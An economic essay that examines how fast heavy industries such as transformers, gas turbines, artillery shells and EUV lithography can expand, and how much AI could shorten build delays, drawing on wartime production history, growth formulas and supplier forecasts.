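Revenue in Siemens Energy's grid division grew 38.7% in its latest quarter, slightly more than Chinese exports grew in 2025, so the export figures are not clear evidence that Chinese makers are expanding faster than Western ones. Chinese makers do seem to have had shorter queues. People's Daily's *Why Chinese transformers are in high demand globally* (March 2026) reported that many makers had full order books, with some data-centre orders running through 2027. A wait from March 2026 to the end of 2027 would have been less than two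 years, compared with the 128 weeks that American buyers faced in 2025.

Growth may have continued since. DirectIndustry's *Chinese Transformer Exports Hit Record High, Tianan Accelerates Global Expansion* (2026), a vendor's page, reports that exports in the first quarter of 2026 were 43% higher than a year earlier. But it gives their value as 13.8 billion yuan, less than in an average quarter of 2025, so its figures may cover fewer products than the 2025 data.

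A Chinese maker probably takes less risk in building a new plant for foreign customers. The home market is more than three times as large as exports, so the maker could sell more at home if foreign orders stopped. GE Vernova has no comparable alternative market for its turbines.

### Artillery shells

The American effort to make more 155 mm artillery shells is the clearest recent case of an urgent, well-funded expansion that fell short. American factories made 14,500 shells a month when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). The Defense Post's *US Army Q4 Plan to Produce 100,000 Artillery Shells Delayed* reports that early in 2024 the Army set targets of 60,000 a month for that October, 75,000 for April 2025 and 100,000 for October 2025.

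Output of 155mm shells grew about 50% a year until it reached 40,000 a month in the summer of 2024, then stopped rising. *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) reported that it was still 40,000 in July 2025. By March 2026 it had fallen to 36,000, according to a Pentagon inspector general's report summarised in Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026). Over the whole four years, output grew 25% a year, while the Army had planned for about 70%.

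The Army could not get enough metal shell bodies, which are made in one set of factories and filled with explosive in another. A new $500 million plant in Mesquite, Texas, was supposed to supply more, but *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) reports that it produced no usable parts, which set back the whole programme. Meanwhile, the Army opened a plant in Kansas that can fill 12,000 shells a month (U.S. Army, *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*), but that plant cannot raise total output without more shell bodies.

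Fear of idle plants explains little of this shortfall, because the Army was both the customer and a major investor, and it wanted the shells as soon as possible. The contractor in Texas, General Dynamics' munitions division, did later take on some of the cost, though, and will finish the plant with its own money, as Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) reports. The shell programme is thus the best evidence among the five cases for the ceiling view, at least for industry as it works now.

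But one failed plant does not prove a lasting limit. In the 1940s Ford built an enormous bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, that was a disappointment for a long time. Car-making methods did not suit aircraft, and Ford needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had expected. By 1944, however, Willow Run was the outstanding example of aircraft mass production. The delay did less harm to total aircraft output than Mesquite's failure did to shell output, because 54 plants or groups of plants were making airframes by the end of 1942, while the shell programme had few other sources of metal parts.

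### The rates side by side

If output rises from *Q₀* to *Q₁* in *n* years, its average yearly growth is

$$g = \left(\frac{Q_1}{Q_0}\right)^{1/n} - 1$$

| Industry and measure | Period | Start | End | Growth per year | Who bore most of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft, airframe weight | 1940–44 | 24.6 million lb | 1,101 million lb | 159% | Government |
| US machine tools, value of output | 1939–41 | $200 million | $775–840 million | 97–105% | Mixed |
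| US metalworking, output index | 1939–44 | 83 | 382 | 36% | Mostly government |
| Gas turbines, US shipments | 1998–2002 | 1 (index) | about 5 | about 50% | Makers and power developers |
| TSMC advanced packaging, wafers a month | 2023–26 | 15,000 | 90,000–120,000 | 82–100% | TSMC |
| Chinese transformers, value of exports | 2024–25 | 47.5 billion yuan | 64.6 billion yuan | 36% | Makers |
| US artillery shells, output a month | 2022–26 | 14,500 | 36,000 | 25% | Government |

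Some rows are more reliable than others. The wartime and shell figures measure production. The packaging figures measure capacity and are partly forecasts, the Chinese figure partly reflects higher prices, and the turbine figure is inferred from the bust.

Even so, the table is strong evidence that heavy industry can expand by more than 10 or 20% a year. The shell programme, which is widely seen as a disappointment, grew more than twice as fast as GE Vernova plans to. Aircraft output multiplied by 45 in four years, whereas growth of 30% a year would multiply it by only 14 in ten years.

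The government carried most of the risk for both aircraft and shells, and its guaranteed purchases removed manufacturers' reason to hold back. But only in the 1940s had it also restricted the ordinary business of thousands of metalworking firms, which freed their factories and workers for war production. The Army of the 2020s had to compete for workers and machinery with a civilian economy that carried on as usual.

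### If every industry expanded at once

Narrower industries grew faster during the war. Aircraft output grew 159% a year and metalworking output 36%. According to the War Production Board, steel output was only about a third higher in 1944 than in 1940, an increase of a little over 7% a year. Steel could have grown somewhat faster, since the board left several newly completed facilities idle early in 1944. But the weapons industries grew so fast largely by taking a bigger share of a slowly growing steel supply.

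A small industry can do this because it needs so little of the economy's resources at first. In an economy of fixed size, an industry that started at 1% and doubled every year would take another 1% of the economy's resources in the first year, 2% in the second and 4% in the third. After five years it would account for 32%, and before the end of the seventh it would need more than the whole economy. Better methods let an industry produce more with the same resources, as they did in aircraft plants, but an industry cannot grow faster than the rest of the economy for long.

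If industries tried to expand together, each would lose some of the advantages that made the historical surges possible, most obviously priority access to materials. Early in 1942, Robert Lovett, the War Department official in charge of the air programme, warned that aircraft would need more than 80% of the country's aluminium, and protested that the Navy was still using it for soda fountains and lockers. The aircraft makers eventually got the metal because others went without, and a government can't give every industry that priority at once.

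Converted factories are limited in the same way. Carmakers could build engines because Americans bought fewer cars. In a general expansion, the obvious factories to convert are those that make consumer goods, and a country that consumes four-fifths of its output has many of them. People would have to accept flat or falling consumption for a while. Wartime governments imposed this on their citizens, but it is less clear who would do so in peacetime. Conversion also helps only once, and a washing machine factory is not much use for making electrical steel.

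Some idle capacity would be available. A factory that works one shift on weekdays runs for about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so running it day and night could roughly quadruple its output if it had the workers and materials. That equals a little over five years of growth at 30% a year. Many industries could do this at the same time. But steel mills and aluminium smelters already run around the clock, and turbine and transformer makers with years of orders have probably used much of their spare capacity.

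Gains from simpler designs and better methods would hold up best in a general expansion, because one factory's improvements don't reduce another's. These gains might even spread faster, since larger volumes make it worthwhile to build production lines and special tools. Output per aircraft worker rose more than fourfold in a little over three years during the war, but mechanics had previously assembled each plane by hand, and most factories today have less to gain. Factories that make large transformers may be among the exceptions, since they still build them largely to individual specifications.

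A government could also guarantee purchases from many industries, which would make managers less afraid of idle plants but would not produce more copper or machine tools. If every firm had guaranteed customers and competed for the same materials, much of the money would go into higher prices until the suppliers expanded too. The wartime authorities dealt with this by allocating steel, copper and aluminium directly. That system did not satisfy the air force until the second quarter of 1943, three years after Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes.

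Labour would be the largest difference under full automation. Wartime aircraft employment grew from about 100,000 to 2.1 million by drawing in women, workers from other industries and unemployed people. An automated economy, unlike the wartime one, would make its own additional workers. It would need metal, chips and power to make them, while every other industry also needed more of these inputs. The metalworking boom comes closest to such an expansion, with growth above 30% a year across a wide range of products. It lasted five years and depended on a steel industry that was growing by 7%.

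## Substitutes for scarce equipment, and lithography, which has almost none

Whether steel output growing by 7% a year can hold back an economy growing by 30% depends on how much of the steel the economy can replace. The same is true of turbines, transformers and chipmaking machines. Data-centre builders who cannot get large gas turbines have found several substitutes, though most are more expensive or less convenient. Chipmakers have found very few substitutes for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines.

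### What a missing input costs

The *σ* in the weak-links formula is the elasticity of substitution. For two inputs, it is the percentage by which the ratio of their quantities changes when the ratio of their prices changes by 1%. If turbines become 10% more expensive relative to piston engines and buyers then use about 20% fewer turbines per engine, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 2.5% fewer, it is 0.25. If the elasticity is zero, firms need the two inputs in fixed proportions whatever they cost.

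Suppose that one input makes up 1% of an economy's costs and its quantity cannot grow at all, while the quantity of everything else rises tenfold. If the elasticity *σ* is constant, output rises by a factor of

$$Y = \left(0.99 \times 10^{r} + 0.01\right)^{1/r}, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The formula is undefined at an elasticity of exactly 1, where output rises by a factor of 10^0.99. The table also shows what happens if everything else rises a hundredfold.

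| Elasticity | Output, other inputs ×10 | Output, other inputs ×100 | Scarce input's share of costs at ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.9 | 98 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 9.8 | 95 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 50 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 91% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the economy loses only 8% of its output to the shortage over the first tenfold expansion. With an elasticity of 0.25, it loses more than half, and output can never rise much above 4.6 times its starting level. An economy growing 30% a year would reach that level in about six years.

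Elasticities of substitution are usually lower in the short run. The owner of a finished data centre designed for grid power can do little when a transformer fails to arrive, but a developer still choosing a site can design the data centre around gas engines.

### Power without the large turbines

Utilities like large gas turbines because they use little fuel. Combined with a steam turbine that runs on their waste heat, they turn more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. But after the wait for the turbines, such a plant takes about two more years to build. Data-centre developers care more about how soon they get power than about saving fuel. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) observe in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* that whichever supplier has free capacity and a credible delivery date tends to win the order, almost regardless of how good its machines are.

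Much of what developers buy instead is small. A converted jet engine, or aeroderivative turbine, is an aircraft engine fixed to the ground with a generator on its shaft. Small industrial turbines work in the same way, but engineers design them for use on land. Piston engines resemble those in ships and in diesel backup generators, and burn natural gas. Solid-oxide fuel cells, made by the American company Bloom Energy, turn gas into electricity without burning it. At the end of 2025, Pandey and colleagues gave these prices and times:

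| Equipment | Size of one unit (MW) | Cost per kilowatt | Lead time (months) | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted jet engines | 30–60 | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 | 2–4 weeks |
| Small industrial turbines | 5–50 | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 | weeks for the smallest |
| Piston engines | 3–20 | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 | up to 10 months for the larger ones |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 | $3,000–4,000 | | weeks |

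Renting is faster still. Elon Musk's company xAI could open Colossus quickly because it rented 16 MW turbines and truck-mounted engines, and it had more than 500 MW of turbines near its sites by late 2025. Fermi America, a developer, bought used turbines, which can arrive in less than a year. But a second-hand turbine adds to the world's generating capacity only if it would otherwise have stood idle or been scrapped, and the supply of such turbines is limited.

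Leaving the grid requires spare capacity, because a single power plant has to be as reliable as a network that supplies power 99.93% of the time. In one example from Pandey and colleagues, a data centre that needs 200 MW installs 26 engines of 11 MW each, for a total of 286 MW. Nine jet-engine turbines of 30 MW each would also be enough. Meta's project in Ohio gets its 200 MW from 30 machines of four different models with a total capacity of 306 MW, apparently because the builder took whatever it could get in time.

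The small machines also need more maintenance. A 2 GW plant made of 5 MW engines would have at least 400 of them, and if each needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, the plant would need about 1,750 services a year. Fuel-cell stacks last only five or six years. A permit to run gas engines or turbines on site can also take a year or more, even in Texas.

New suppliers have entered the market too. Doosan, a Korean company that used to build Mitsubishi's designs, now makes a large turbine of its own and has an order from xAI for 1.9 GW. The Finnish ship-engine maker Wärtsilä has signed contracts with American data centres for 800 MW. Boom Supersonic, which is developing an airliner, has a 1.2 GW contract for turbines based on its aircraft engine. By the end of 2025, twelve suppliers had each won orders from American data centres for more than 400 MW of on-site gas power.

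These amounts are small beside the shortage. Bloom expected to be able to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, and Boom plans to reach 2 GW of turbines a year by the end of 2028. Caterpillar's output of small turbines averaged about 0.6 GW a year between 2020 and 2024, and the company plans to make two and a half times as many by 2030 as in 2024. If all three succeed, they will together make about 5.5 GW a year. Siemens Energy forecasts that data centres will account for about 40 GW a year of turbine demand.

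Production of piston engines may have more room to grow, since many companies already make very similar diesel engines. One campus in Texas has ordered 2.3 GW of piston engines. Yet Caterpillar plans only to double its engine production between 2024 and 2030, which is 12% a year, and Wärtsilä promises a smaller increase because it wants to see whether the demand lasts. Lead times for every kind of generator were rising in late 2025. Buyers who switch from large turbines to other machines lengthen the wait for those machines.

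A replacement also helps less if it needs the same scarce parts. Four Western companies cast most of the blades for gas turbines and also supply makers of jet engines, so a converted jet engine competes for the same castings as the large turbine it replaces. Piston engines avoid this bottleneck almost entirely because they run at 600 to 700°C and consist mostly of ordinary iron, steel and aluminium. All of the gas generators still need transformers and switchgear, which is one reason RAND found that going off-grid leaves data centres exposed to many of the same shortages.

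Solid-state transformers might replace some of that equipment. They change voltage with fast semiconductor switches and a small high-frequency transformer, so they need much less copper and electrical steel. Current designs are for the medium voltages found within a data centre or at its edge, so they could replace distribution transformers and some of the equipment behind them, but not the large units that connect a site to a transmission line. The technology is new, and its makers have not yet shown that they can deliver gigawatts a year, so for now I would leave it out of any estimate of supply.

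### How far money can replace a turbine

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that power would probably be the first limit AI companies meet, followed by chip manufacturing. In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

An AI company might pay for almost any source of power if it lets a data centre open sooner. According to Pandey and colleagues, a data centre that rents out AI computing earns $10 to 12 billion a year per gigawatt, so opening a 200 MW site six months early brings in $1 to 1.2 billion. The 286 MW of engines for that site would cost about $570 million, and the same capacity in fuel cells at most $1.1 billion. Revenue is not profit, but once the owner has bought the chips, an idle month costs almost as much as a working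 one. Patel and Dean's argument about paying double for turbines supports the same conclusion.

The growth of data centres so far supports Ho and colleagues. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. But this is partly because the large sites that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush, as Pandey and colleagues point out. In Texas, developers were requesting tens of gigawatts of grid connections every month by late 2025, but barely more than one gigawatt had been approved in the previous year. Sites opening in 2027 and 2028 will be a better test of Ho and colleagues' view.

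The willingness-to-pay argument is much weaker for the rest of the economy. An aluminium smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of metal, so one that draws a gigawatt makes roughly 630,000 tonnes a year. At $3,000 a tonne, that metal is worth less than $2 billion, about a sixth of what the data centre earns from the same power. A gigawatt of fuel cells at $4,000 a kilowatt would cost the smelter two years' sales. AI companies can therefore outbid smelters for the available turbines, but an economy in which every industry grows 30% a year needs a substitute that smelters can also afford.

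Solar panels with batteries come closest, because the world already makes several hundred gigawatts of panels a year. A panel in Texas produces about a fifth of its rated output on average, so a steady gigawatt takes about 5 GW of panels, plus perhaps 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the night. If panels cost $1 a watt installed and batteries $200 a kilowatt-hour, the total is $8.6 billion, which is less than a year's revenue for the data centre. The plant would need no fuel, but it would need about 100 square kilometres of land and another source of power for cloudy weeks. Covering the whole 40 GW a year that Siemens Energy attributes to data centres would take 200 GW of the world's panels each year.

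The cost matters more for industry in general. Factories that can slow down at night need fewer batteries, and Binder calculates that an economy running on solar panels with four hours of storage would still grow well above 30% a year, before accounting for build delays. A lack of gas turbines would therefore slow an automated economy but not stop it, as long as makers of panels, batteries and the equipment to connect them could expand fast enough.

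### ASML's output

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography is harder to substitute for. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machines work in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss polishes the mirrors to within a fraction of a nanometre. A laser built by another German firm, Trumpf, turns tens of thousands of tin droplets a second into hot plasma, which emits the light. ASML has no other supplier for either the mirrors or the laser.

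Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) says that ASML received €4.1 billion for 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each. When a data-centre developer pays double for power, additional fuel cells are built, but a chipmaker who offers ASML double mostly takes a competitor's place in the queue.

Even so, ASML is expanding faster than the turbine makers. It shipped 44 of its standard EUV machines in 2025. In July, it told investors that it expected to ship about 65 in 2026, would raise capacity by about 30% in 2027, and was looking into another 30% for 2028 (ASML 2026). The last two columns of the table show how the number of machines in use would grow from an assumed 300 at the end of 2025, a round number equal to about seven years of shipments at the 2025 rate.

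| Year | Machines shipped | In use at year's end | Growth in machines in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | 300 | |
| 2026 | about 65 | 365 | 22% |
| 2027 | about 85 | 450 | 23% |
| 2028 | about 110, if approved | 560 | 24% |

Shipments would rise 36% a year over the three years, more than explosive growth requires. Part of this rise is recovery from a fall in sales after 2023, when ASML sold 53 EUV machines. Measured from 2023, shipments would grow about 16% a year to reach the level planned for 2028. But chip output depends on all the machines in use, and their number would grow by less than 25% a year.

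ASML has raised its plans as orders have come in. MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives the April target as at least 60 machines for 2026 and at least 80 for 2027. On the July call, transcribed in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), the finance chief, Roger Dassen, described 85 machines as a balance between what customers wanted and what ASML was asking of its suppliers. He also said ASML was preparing for 110 machines without waiting for all the orders, which is bolder than anything the turbine makers have announced. In October, dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026) quoted the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that ASML was looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase for 2028.

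Fouquet said in July that both 30% increases would fit into ASML's existing cleanrooms, so floor space is not yet the limit. The optics may be a tighter constraint. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss, its optics supplier, to prepare for far fewer immersion machines than customers turned out to want. These machines are an older type that prints with longer-wavelength light through a film of water, and shipments of them were still low in the first half of 2026. So Zeiss can take six months or more to recover from a bad forecast, even for a mature product it already makes in quantity.

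A new production line for EUV mirrors must take considerably longer, because Zeiss would need new polishing and measuring machines and people who can use them. If it takes three years, the same calculation applies as for transformer factories. To grow 30% a year, Zeiss would have to start building new capacity each year equal to 58% of what it already has. ASML would be asking Zeiss to do this based on a demand forecast, only a year or two after asking it to cut back.

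### Ways round the EUV machine

Chipmakers can get more wafers out of each machine. ASML's current model exposes 230 wafers an hour, and the model due in early 2027 will expose 260. According to MarketBeat, ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source that should allow about 330 by 2031. That would be a 43% increase over five years, or 7.5% a year. Dassen said the 30% increase in machines for 2027 will increase the wafer capacity added by about 45%, because slower models will no longer be in production. Chipmakers can also buy upgrades for machines they already own, which is quicker than waiting for new ones.

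If the 300 existing machines average 170 wafers an hour, and the speed of ASML's new machines rises from 230 in 2026 to 260 in 2028, total exposure capacity grows about 31% a year, before counting any upgrades. Output of finished wafers will grow more slowly, because the newest processors and memory chips need more EUV exposures per wafer than older ones.

Newer machines, called High-NA, collect light over a wider angle, so they print finer lines and can do in one exposure what takes a standard machine several. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using High-NA to make some layers of a commercial processor. But an analyst on ASML's July call noted that TSMC has called the machines too expensive, and Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC plans to adopt them only in 2030 or 2031. High-NA machines also come from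 ASML and Zeiss, so they don't spread the work over more companies.

The closest thing to a substitute for an EUV machine is an immersion machine, which can print one fine layer in several exposures. ASML notes that memory makers are replacing these multiple exposures with a single EUV exposure because it costs less. A chipmaker that could not get EUV machines could switch back to immersion. If three or four immersion exposures replace one EUV exposure, matching an EUV machine that exposes 230 wafers an hour would take 690 to 920 immersion exposures an hour. That would require two or three immersion machines running at 330 wafers an hour, the speed of ASML's next model.

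ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and intends to raise its capacity to make them by 30%, or 39 machines, in 2027. If all 39 were used to replace EUV, they would do the work of 14 to 19 EUV machines, adding about a fifth to the 85 that ASML plans to ship. But each extra exposure requires more etching and cleaning, which need their own machines and cleanroom space, and misalignment between exposures ruins more chips. The method probably becomes impractical at the finest sizes. Chipmakers also need immersion machines, which are themselves on back order, for the less demanding layers of the same chips. Chinese companies have the most reason to test the method's limits because export controls bar them from buying EUV machines.

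Improving the chips themselves contributes more. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. Computing power per chip rose by about 21% because customers moved to a more powerful model. That model may use more silicon per chip, so computation per exposure may have risen by less. Over a longer period, the energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by about 40% a year. If computation per exposure improves by 25% a year, then with exposure capacity growing 31% a year, the world could make about 64% more computing power each year.

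Since 2024, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown much faster than that, by about 2.5 times a year. AI chips can outgrow the lithography they depend on only by taking capacity from phones, laptops and other products. At these rates, their share of all EUV exposures has to grow by about half each year. If that share is now a fifth, it would reach 100% in roughly four years, and well before then phone makers would be bidding hard to keep their capacity. Scarce lithography is therefore likely to slow the growth of AI computing around the end of the decade, even if ASML meets all its current plans.

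Explosive growth of the whole economy requires less of lithography than the present AI boom does. Computing power growing by 64% a year would more than keep up with an economy growing by 30%. Explosive growth therefore doesn't require the semiconductor supply to double every year, though the reader who pressed Binder on this is right that it can't on present plans. One manufacturing forecast had advanced chip production growing by at most 18% a year with AI doing all the office work. Under ASML's plans, exposure capacity is set to grow faster than that without any such help, though the rising number of exposures per chip will offset some of the difference.

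After 2028, growth in the number of machines in use depends on whether ASML and Zeiss keep expanding. If shipments stayed at 110 a year, that growth would fall from 24% in 2028 to about 12% in 2032. If shipments kept rising 30% a year, ASML would have to deliver about 314 machines in 2032, seven times as many as in 2025, and its existing cleanrooms would almost certainly be too small.

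## Which steps AI could shorten

ASML, Zeiss, and the makers of transformers and turbines could keep growing for longer if AI helped them make each machine faster or build more factories. AI that can do only office work could take over much of the specification, design, purchasing and planning, but it could do little to shorten the days a transformer spends in a drying oven. Buyers spend most of the lead time in a queue, so AI would help them most by raising the number of machines factories deliver each year.

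### A large transformer from order to operation

A utility's specification sets the transformer's voltages, permitted energy losses and size. Writing the specification and designing a core and coils to meet it are mostly mental work, so AI could probably do both much faster. Approval of the drawings may be slower to change, because utilities expect transformers to last for decades and will want someone they trust to check the design. AI might save more time by helping utilities agree on standard designs, which makers could build without new drawings for every order. AVEVA's *How to build a power transformer* (2025) counts 80,000 varieties of small transformer in the United States.

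AI could find suppliers and compare their offers within hours, but mills would still have to roll the electrical steel and draw the copper wire. Workers stack the core and wind the coils mainly by hand. Winding a large transformer is difficult because the conductor is a cable of separately insulated copper strands that repeatedly swap positions along its length.

Physical processes limit how fast a transformer can be dried. In vapour-phase drying, operators put the coils in a vacuum chamber and spray them with hot solvent, which heats the insulation and drives out the water. In a sample run that Steeves gives in *Vapor phase transformer drying*, the spraying took about 105 hours. The operators then drain the solvent and lower the pressure until the last 5 to 10% of the water evaporates. Conventional hot-air drying can take more than seven days for a 220,000-volt transformer, according to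 Your Electrical Guide.

AI might still shorten drying a little. Factories often set a minimum drying time based on the size of the load, and software that predicted the remaining moisture more accurately could let them end some runs sooner. Steeves also notes that a dry coil sometimes sits under oil until the factory floor is ready for it. If it sits in the drying chamber, better scheduling would free the chamber for the next coil.

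The maker tests the finished transformer in a high-voltage hall that imitates grid conditions. These tests are partly a physical process and partly a form of approval, since the utility won't accept the unit without them. Transport requires permits and route planning as well as careful driving. One British transformer weighed 174 tonnes and travelled with a police escort. Installation is mostly manual work.

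### A heavy-duty gas turbine from order to operation

A turbine needs less design work per order, because makers sell fixed models and mainly adapt the power plant around them. Most of the design work goes into new models. GE planned to run its 9HA.02 turbine for about 200 hours, or roughly a tenth of the nearly three months of testing, according to GE's *Feeling the burn inside the boot camp for elite gas turbines*. Engineers also had to analyse the data and sometimes adjust the blades or cooling passages. AI could speed up the analysis, but the turbine would still have to run for 200 hours.

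Two experts at the American power research institute EPRI said in Power Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030* that the main bottlenecks for models already in production are rotor forgings and the blades that sit in the hottest gas. Makers have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades and fitted those parts on site later so that construction could continue.

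To cast a blade, a foundry coats a wax model in layers of ceramic, melts out the wax and pours metal into the shell. Each ceramic layer takes 4 to 6 hours to dry, and the first can take 24, according to PBS's *Casting process from A to Z*. At those rates, a seven-layer shell would need two to two and a half days of drying. But getting from a drawing to a finished blade takes a few months, and sometimes years. Most of that time is presumably spent on toolmaking, trial castings, machining, inspection and waiting.

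Rotors are a harder case. Power Magazine's *MD&A Positions Itself as Alternative Source for 7FA and 7EA Gas Turbine* describes how MD&A, a repair company that Mitsubishi owns, spent a decade learning to make rotor parts for two older GE turbines. The company bought turbines that had never run and measured their parts, and it tested used parts to destruction to identify the materials. Scanners could not show how GE had coated and hardened the surfaces, so experienced people had to work that out. MD&A then searched the world for suppliers able to forge and machine the parts. AI could have shortened the search and the drawing work, but probably not the trial forgings and checks. An MD&A engineer said such parts take several years to produce, though some of that time is surely spent waiting in a queue.

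Machining a rotor takes a very large lathe. Cutting Tool Engineering describes machines at turbine factories in Georgia and South Carolina that can turn 200-ton rotors 50 feet long. AI could plan the cuts and reduce the lathe's idle time, but a factory whose lathe already runs all day needs a second one to machine more rotors.

A heavy-duty turbine might need another 18 months of site work after delivery, GE Vernova says in Power Magazine's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*. A converted jet engine could be running about six months after delivery. The average lead time for a gas turbine was about two years in 2021, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. If factory work takes no longer than that, site work for a heavy-duty turbine would make up at least two-fifths of the time from the start of production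 to operation.

| Step | Mainly | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | thinking | |
| Engineering design | thinking, then approval | |
| Purchasing | thinking | |
| Materials | physical process | several years for rotor forgings, including queues |
| Qualifying a new supplier | approval | about a decade for MD&A's rotor parts, including design |
| Winding coils | manual work | |
| Casting blades | physical process and manual work | a few months to years, from drawing to finished blade |
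| Drying a transformer | physical process | more than 4 days with hot solvent, more than 7 with hot air |
| Machining a rotor | physical process | |
| Testing | physical process and approval | nearly 3 months for a new turbine model |
| Transport | manual work, after permits | |
| Installation | manual work | 18 months of site work for a large turbine |

### What faster thinking does to the build delay

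Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. The same law applies to a build delay. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and AI does it *s* times faster, the total speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

| Share of the time that is thinking | Thinking 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
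| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

If half the time needed to build equipment is spent on thinking, and AI does that thinking ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster. A transformer that takes 50 weeks to build would then take 27 or 28. The gain is proportionally smaller for a turbine that needs two years of factory work and 18 months of site work. If half the factory work is thinking that AI does ten times faster, and the site work takes as long as before, the total falls from 3.5 years to 2.6.

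Cutting build delays by about half would speed up growth in a fully automated economy. In the toy economy that reinvests all its output, cutting every build delay from a year to 0.55 years raises the growth rate from 0.49 to 0.58.

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps stay the same, but AI might find ways to skip some of them. Printing the ceramic shell for a casting replaces seven conventional steps. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Investment Casting* (2022), which repeats a vendor's claims, says a foundry with such a printer could begin casting new parts in as little as ten days, whereas the first castings of the most sophisticated parts otherwise take 52 to 80 weeks. The ten days do not include proving that a new blade will survive in a turbine.

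Printing can also replace the casting itself. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Metal steam turbine blade shows cutting edge potential* reports that researchers at the US government lab have 3D-printed large rotating blades for steam turbines. Gas turbine blades work at much higher temperatures, so this does not yet remove the worst bottleneck. If AI could design and test such methods quickly, it might save far more time than it would by drawing up today's designs faster.

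### Why output per factory matters more

Building each unit faster helps today's buyers much less. Suppose a transformer takes 50 weeks to build and its buyer first waits 78 weeks for a production slot, for a lead time of 128 weeks. Building it 1.8 times faster cuts the lead time by about 17%. The actual cut may be smaller, because engineers can draw up the design while the order is in the queue. If they finish before the slot opens, drawing it up faster saves the buyer no time.

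More output from each factory shortens the wait for every buyer in the queue. If GE Vernova's factories made 10% more than the planned 20 GW of turbines a year, the time needed to clear its order book would fall from 6.1 to 5.5 years, saving a new buyer almost seven months.

A small improvement to the machine that limits a factory's output can therefore shorten waits considerably. Suppose a transformer factory has a two-year queue and its drying chamber limits output. If better controls cut each drying run from seven days to six, each transformer takes only one day less to make. But the chamber can process 17% more transformers a year, which shortens the queue by more than three months.

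Reducing waste has the same effect. If a foundry scraps 30 of every 100 blades and better process control halves that number, the foundry delivers 85 good blades instead of 70, or 21% more, from the same furnaces. The Vanguard USA reports that Edgar Lara-Curzio of Oak Ridge, who chaired a 2026 workshop on the turbine supply chain, called for technologies to improve yields until the country can build more factories.

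Mitsubishi's experience suggests how much output better planning can add. Its turbine factory used to assemble machines in the sequence customers ordered them, so workers kept switching between models. The company expects that building five to ten units of the same model in a row will save much of the time lost to switching. Staff have proposed more than 1,000 improvements, which together may let it raise shipments by at least 30% by fiscal 2028. *Monozukuri* (Elliott 2026), an article on the company's website, also links the 30% increase to these improvements and does not credit AI.

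Working out improvements like these mostly takes thought, so AI might find them faster and in more factories. But the 30% increase is the company's forecast and amounts to only about 7% a year from fiscal 2024. Mitsubishi is still evaluating the further 50% increase that would roughly double its output. On this timetable, it would grow more slowly than GE Vernova until 2028, and far more slowly than the 26% a year that doubling its capacity by 2027 would have required.

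AI could also shorten the construction of factories. A new transformer plant takes three years to build. If AI halved that time by speeding up factory design, permit applications and purchasing, an industry growing 30% a year would have to start new capacity each year equal to 39% of what it already has, instead of 58%. Makers would also have to predict demand only 18 months ahead, which should make them less afraid of building too much.

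Customers will queue if an industry has too few production lines, however quickly each factory can build a unit. *Transformed!* (2001), an article in the equipment maker ABB's magazine, ABB Review, described a transformer factory in Georgia where robots made the tanks and machines wound entire coils without an operator. According to ABB, automation had halved labour costs and cut cycle times by 90%. The factory mainly made distribution transformers, and American buyers later waited about 75 weeks for some transformers of that type.

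### AI directing human workers

In Forethought's research note, Davidson and Hadshar describe a stage they call AI-directed human labour, in which people still do most of the physical work but AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI can watch and advise them as they work. AI could also use the recordings to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. This stage would not require better robots, so Davidson and Hadshar expect it to come before fully automated factories.

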